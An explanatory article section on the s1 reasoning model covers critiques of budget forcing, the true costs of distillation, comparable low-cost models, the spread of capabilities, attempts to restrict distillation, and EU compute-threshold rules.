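*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) examined the two halves of budget forcing separately. Wu analysed s1-32B's published outputs and ran four other models on AIME24. Lower length limits reduced accuracy in every model that Wu could cut short, including Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which did not have s1's training. Problems need solutions of different lengths, so each lower limit makes the model answer a few more of them prematurely. The results look like test-time scaling when plotted from the lowest limit to the highest. Wu contrasts this with R1-Zero, whose reasoning grew longer and more accurate during training.

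This is a fair objection to treating the curve as a reproduction of o1's. Most of s1's curve shows how much accuracy the model loses when software cuts its reasoning short, and only the last few points show a gain over its normal performance. It is still useful to be able to reduce computation with a predictable loss of accuracy. Wu found that s1-32B could give correct answers with as little as a third of its original reasoning.

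The extensions fared worse. Wu added "Wait" up to seven times, and after the fourth, s1-32B's accuracy went up and down because the model kept changing its answer to a single problem. In another example, a model first answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, switched to the right answer after one "Wait", and switched back after the next. Without knowing the right answer, a user can't tell when to stop adding "Wait". More often the response didn't change at all, and DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 87% of the time after a second "Wait".

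Other teams found similar results. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) reported that longer traces contain more self-revision, which often lowers accuracy. In *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), Metel, Cui and colleagues tested two small models distilled from R1 and found that accuracy rose with the first extensions, then became unstable. They got better results by letting the model refer back only to its first attempt and the shortest later one, on the theory that long attempts are more likely to contain errors.

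The s1 paper's own results on extending reasoning with "Wait" are mixed. On the 2025 AIME, s1-32B solved 8 problems without an extension, 9 with one, 10 with two and 11 with four, which suggests that "Wait" helps this model. But when the group retrained on R1's traces for the same questions, extensions did not improve scores on either year's AIME. Perhaps R1's traces had already taught the model to recheck its work.

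Muennighoff and colleagues asked whether budget forcing would extend further in a model trained with reinforcement learning. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer using Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller and newer model. The researchers first tested early stopping on the original model. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, it reached the limit on every AIME problem, and forcing an answer raised accuracy by 8.9 points. On GPQA Diamond the gain was 56.2 points. These gains are partly due to the weak baseline, since a model that reaches the limit without being forced to answer usually gives no answer.

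They then trained the model by reinforcement learning under the same limit, giving no reward to unfinished answers. It became far better at answering within 4,000 tokens but barely used more when allowed to. With 64,000 tokens available, it scored about 30 points below the original model on the AIME. Adding "Wait" up to four times made it write roughly 2,600 more tokens per problem. This left its AIME accuracy unchanged but raised its scores by 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 on a programming test. This was a hard case for budget forcing because the training had taught the model to be brief. Zavidnyi and colleagues also caution that their models were small and that most of their experiments used a single training run.

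The s1 paper had anticipated part of this criticism. It states that the gains from extending the reasoning flatten out and that the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, sets a hard limit. It also attributes s1's wide range of accuracies partly to the predictable effect of cutting reasoning short. For the repetitive loops, it proposes varying the added word, penalizing repetition or sampling more randomly. Wu tried the last two on other models and found that a repetition penalty was largely ineffective, while more random sampling reduced repetition but usually lowered accuracy too.

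Muennighoff and colleagues also suggested running several attempts in parallel. They had initially argued that one long trace should work better than many separate attempts, because later steps can build on earlier ones. Their evidence was that s1-32B beat the most common of 64 answers from the original Qwen model, but that comparison mixes the effects of fine-tuning and longer reasoning. When they ran 16 parallel attempts with s1-32B itself and used a second model to score the steps, accuracy scaled better than with a single long trace. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* likewise found that parallel attempts scaled better in R1 and two other reasoning models.

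Researchers have since adapted budget forcing to tasks where continuing gives the model something new to work with. In *UniT* (2026), an image-generating model that stops early receives the instruction "Let's edit the image" and revises its picture. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) applies the idea to AI agents that search the web. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the agent got five extensions of 15 tool calls each, so it could look for new evidence instead of rereading its own reasoning.

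## What the low cost shows about the spread of AI capabilities

In February 2025, s1 made the news for its low training cost, with headlines such as SiliconANGLE's *New LLM developed for under $50 outperforms OpenAI’s o1-preview* (2025) and Gizmodo's *New AI Reasoning Model Rivaling OpenAI Trained on Less Than $50*. TechSpot's *Researchers create reasoning model for under $50, performs similar to OpenAI's o1* explained that this was the price of renting the chips, which cost about $25,000 each to buy. SiliconANGLE reported that Muennighoff had told TechCrunch the computing cost about $20.

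### What the figure covers

Training took about seven GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), which at $2 to $3 an hour comes to $14 to $21, consistent with the $20 figure. The upper rate is realistic, since Simon Willison, in *nanochat*, puts the rent for eight H100s in October 2025 at about $24 an hour, or $3 each. A $6 estimate for the same run, relayed on Willison's weblog, would require chips at less than a dollar an hour.

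All of these figures are for one successful training run. The comparison run on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours, which would cost about $800 to $1,200 at the same rates. The group also trained on several other selections of examples. Before any training, Gemini generated 59,029 reasoning traces averaging about 3,600 tokens, or about 210 million in total, and Claude graded roughly 100,000 attempts by the two Qwen models. The $20 also excludes failed experiments and ten researchers' time.

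Pretraining is the largest omission. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Qwen2.5-32B has about 32.5 billion parameters, and the usual figure for its pretraining data is 18 trillion tokens:

6 × 32.5 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations

An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 such operations a second. If the chips averaged 40% of that speed, pretraining would take about 2.5 million GPU-hours, or $5 million to $7 million at the same rental rates. This rough estimate puts the cost of Qwen's pretraining at several hundred thousand times that of s1's fine-tuning. Alibaba paid for the pretraining and released the model for free.

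Google likewise paid to develop the Gemini model that generated the traces. BGR noted at the time that training this cheaply is possible only after someone has built a frontier model to distil.

Press figures for other models also omit some costs. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of making R1 at $300,000, but that sum covers the reasoning training and not the base model.

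### Other low-cost reasoning models

Several teams did similar work that winter. NovaSky, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, released *Sky-T1* in early January 2025, before R1 came out. It collected answers from Alibaba's open-weight reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and discarded the wrong ones. Training *Sky-T1* on the remaining 17,000 answers took 19 hours using eight H100s and cost about $450.

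The start-up Bespoke Labs then repeated NovaSky's procedure with R1 as the teacher. Generating the data took an hour and a half, and the resulting model, *Bespoke-Stratos*, appeared two days after R1. It scored 63.3% on AIME24, compared with Sky-T1's 43.3%. The better teacher probably explains much of the difference, but Bespoke Labs had also replaced NovaSky's faulty answer checker, which often failed to recognize correct answers. The old checker had kept only 25% of the mathematics solutions, and the new one kept 73%.

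For s1.1, Muennighoff and colleagues also changed the teacher model, replacing Gemini's reasoning traces with R1's for the same 1,000 questions. The resulting model did much better than s1-32B on the 2025 AIME.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the smallest training set, 817 examples, in *LIMO*. They started with tens of millions of problems and discarded first those that a small mathematics model could solve, then those that R1 and similar models solved too often. Human experts and several models, including R1, supplied the solutions, which the researchers studied together to work out what made a good one. As with s1, building the small training set took much more work than its size suggests.

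| Model | Examples | Teacher | Training cost | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1-32B | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | about $450 | 43.3 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-32B | 17,000 | R1 | not given | 63.3 |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | about $20 | 56.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 1,000 | R1 | not given | 56.7 |
| LIMO | 817 | R1, other models and people | not given | 57.1 |

All five models started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but their scores are not closely comparable because the teams tested differently. The starting model scored 26.7% on AIME24 in the s1 paper, 16.7% in NovaSky's tests and 16.5% in those of Ye and colleagues. Relative to each team's own baseline, s1-32B gained 23 points without budget forcing and 30 with it, Sky-T1 gained 27 and LIMO gained 41. The table therefore doesn't show which dataset was best. The evidence for large gains is stronger, since several teams found them independently.

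The gains were also uneven across subjects. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, o1-preview scored 73.3%. LIMO came closest with 66.7%, while s1-32B, Bespoke-Stratos and Sky-T1 scored between 56% and 60%. One likely reason is that science questions depend more on knowing particular facts, which a small set of mostly mathematical examples can't supply. The cheap rival to o1 described in headlines had therefore caught up with o1-preview only in competition mathematics.

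Reinforcement learning can further improve a distilled model. Skywork, a Chinese developer, started with the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and trained it on 110,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers, along with programming tasks. The model's score on AIME24 rose from 72.9% to 79.7%, just below R1's 79.8%. Skywork used far more data than s1 did, and its starting model had already been trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 distilled examples.

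### The starting model and the amount of data

Ye and colleagues tested how much the starting model matters by training Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same architecture and size as their Qwen2.5 model, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME24, compared with 57.1% for the Qwen2.5 model. They attribute the difference to Qwen2.5's better pretraining data, particularly in mathematics and code. The two models also differ in other ways, including their instruction training, but a gap of 47 points leaves little doubt that the low-cost recipe needs a strong starting model.

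Smaller models gained less. NovaSky found only modest improvements in models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, and these models often repeated themselves. Bespoke Labs used its 17,000 examples to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME24 score from 10% to 20%. DeepSeek's distilled model of that size, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 43.3% in the same tests.

The best evidence on whether more examples help comes from a project that included both Hashimoto and Muennighoff. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset, mostly by training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 examples at a time. Performance generally rose as they increased the number of examples from 316 to 31,600. The project's successive releases, all tested on models of this size, improved too:

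| Training set | Examples | AIME24 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 |

Dataset size accounts for only part of this improvement. The last release was a fifth larger than the one before, but it raised the 2025 AIME score by almost 15 points because the researchers had also changed the questions and the teacher model. Still, the scores are far higher than that of a model this size trained on 1,000 examples, which Hochlehnert and colleagues measured at 19.0% on AIME24.

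The evidence is mixed at 32 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues reported that a model trained on their 817 examples scored 57.1% on AIME24, compared with 50.2% for one trained on the 114,000 examples of the first OpenThoughts set. But they trained the second model themselves, and it did worse on GPQA and elementary mathematics than Qwen without the extra training, so their training settings may not have suited the larger set. Guha and colleagues report that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on their million-example set matched DeepSeek's distilled model. A thousand examples seem to give a strong model a large first gain, and much bigger sets can add to it.

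Guha and colleagues also tested some of the ideas behind s1K. Choosing questions that were hard, or that drew long answers, raised scores by about four points in mathematics and six in code over choosing at random. Discarding wrong answers brought no clear benefit, which fits the s1 group's decision to keep them. Drawing programming questions from the two best sources gave an average score about five points higher than drawing them from 16, whereas the s1 paper suggests that variety helps.

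They also found that the strongest model isn't always the best teacher. QwQ-32B scored below R1 on several tests, including 23 points lower on one science benchmark, but training on its reasoning traces produced better student models. Keeping a developer's best model private may therefore do little to prevent distillation if a somewhat weaker model with visible reasoning is available.

### How quickly abilities spread

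Within five months of o1's announcement, four small teams had roughly matched or beaten o1-preview in competition mathematics, one of them within two days of R1's release. Meyer (2025) reported in *Reliable ‘reasoning’ AI agents may be just around the corner* that a Hugging Face researcher expected DeepSeek's innovations to lead soon to reasoning agents small enough to run on personal computers and phones. This suggests that a new ability spreads within weeks once people can see its outputs and download a strong model to train on them.

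Gizmodo was more cautious. It compared a distilled model to a JPEG of a photograph, which is good but loses some detail, and noted that s1 did not show how to train a model from scratch for $50. It may be cheap to copy an existing model's capabilities but still expensive to develop more advanced ones.

The AIME24 scores support this. Sky-T1 scored 43.3% against its teacher's 50.0%, s1-32B 56.7% against 60.0%, and Bespoke-Stratos 63.3% against 79.8%. Wu makes the related argument that the purpose of test-time scaling is to reach performance a model could not reach before, which a curve that only resembles o1's does not do.

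The two readings are compatible. Distillation did not make the first reasoning model cheaper to develop, so s1 is poor evidence that the large laboratories were wasting their money, but better evidence that they cannot keep such an ability to themselves for long. Skywork's result also suggests that copies do not always stay behind. Skywork started with a distilled model, trained it further by reinforcement learning, and matched R1 but did not surpass it.

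How fast this ability spread depended on conditions that may not hold for others. Competition mathematics has short answers that software can check, and pretraining data contains a lot of it. An ability that relies on rare knowledge or experience in the physical world might spread much more slowly.

Muennighoff and colleagues saw the spread as a benefit. In the s1 impact statement, they argue that strong reasoning models could raise productivity and help science, but that the lack of transparency around models such as o1 and R1 holds research back. They therefore released their model, data and code. They don't discuss misuse in the statement, though the Alpaca group had weighed it two years earlier before publishing its own recipe. Gizmodo did raise it, reporting fears among AI safety researchers that models anyone can modify will help people produce spam and deepfakes. Cheap fine-tuning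 makes the release of a strong base model more consequential for misuse, because its developer can't know what capabilities others will later bring out.

### Attempts to restrict distillation

Google's terms may have prohibited what the s1 group did. Windows Central's *Forget DeepSeek* credits The Verge with noticing that the terms bar customers from using the Gemini API, which lets software send questions to the model, to develop competing models. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* already contained this rule in May 2024, so it was not a response to s1. It is debatable whether a free research model competes with a commercial service.

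Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since March 2026, keep the rule and widen a related one. The 2024 version barred customers from extracting or replicating the underlying models. The new version also bars reverse engineering, and the ban now covers any component of the service, including its data.

In February 2026 Google reported what it called distillation attacks on Gemini. One campaign sent more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI told the US Congress in a memo that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to copy American models. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek has said that R1 did not learn by copying other models' outputs. Futurism's *Stealing from Thieves* accused Google of a double standard because Google had trained its own models on other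 people's work without paying for it.

Google can look for a campaign of 100,000 requests. The s1 group sent Gemini about 59,000 questions and trained the final model on only 1,000 of the answers. A team that chose its questions first could send just those 1,000, and the requests would be hard to tell apart from ordinary use. Anyone who downloads s1K doesn't need access to Gemini.

Hiding the reasoning traces, as OpenAI did with o1, is probably a stronger defence, because a student model seems to need long traces that include checking and backtracking. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 100,000 mathematics problems with conventional worked solutions instead, its AIME24 score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%.

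But one company's decision to hide its reasoning traces has little effect if others publish theirs. Guha and colleagues say this kind of distillation became possible because users could see the traces of Gemini, QwQ and R1. DeepSeek also explicitly allows others to distil R1, so building Bespoke-Stratos and s1.1 required neither OpenAI's traces nor an exemption from Google's terms.

### Rules based on training compute

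Some AI regulation uses training compute as a proxy for what a model can do. Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model has duties such as documenting it. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

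Fine-tuning s1-32B comes nowhere near this. Sixteen H100s running at full speed for 26 minutes could perform at most about 2.5 × 10^19 operations. The actual number was probably closer to 5 × 10^18, since the model trained on 4.7 million tokens five times over. With the estimate of 3.5 × 10^24 for Qwen's pretraining, the comparison is:

(2.5 × 10^19) / (3.5 × 10^24) ≈ 1/140,000

A third of Qwen's pretraining would be about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, almost 50,000 times the upper limit for s1. The size of Qwen's training data is uncertain, but even if Alibaba had used only a tenth as many tokens, s1 would still fall short of the threshold by a factor of nearly 5,000. The 394-hour run on all 59,000 examples would also have been far below the threshold.

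The one-third rule is still defensible because its purpose is to decide who must document a model and answer for it, and it would be excessive to impose a developer's full duties on every university group that fine-tunes a model for half an hour. Compute thresholds can also identify the expensive models on which distillation depends, but they are a poor way to detect when a model has gained an important ability. Seven GPU-hours of training raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on AIME24 from well below o1-preview's to above it.

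Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses to answer questions. Part of s1-32B's improvement came from writing thousands of tokens per problem, and the user pays for that computation each time.

If the elicitation hypothesis is right, most of the ability was already in Qwen when Alibaba released it, and standard tests of the released model understated what others could soon do with it. A developer can check for this before release by fine-tuning the model on a small set of reasoning traces and retesting it.
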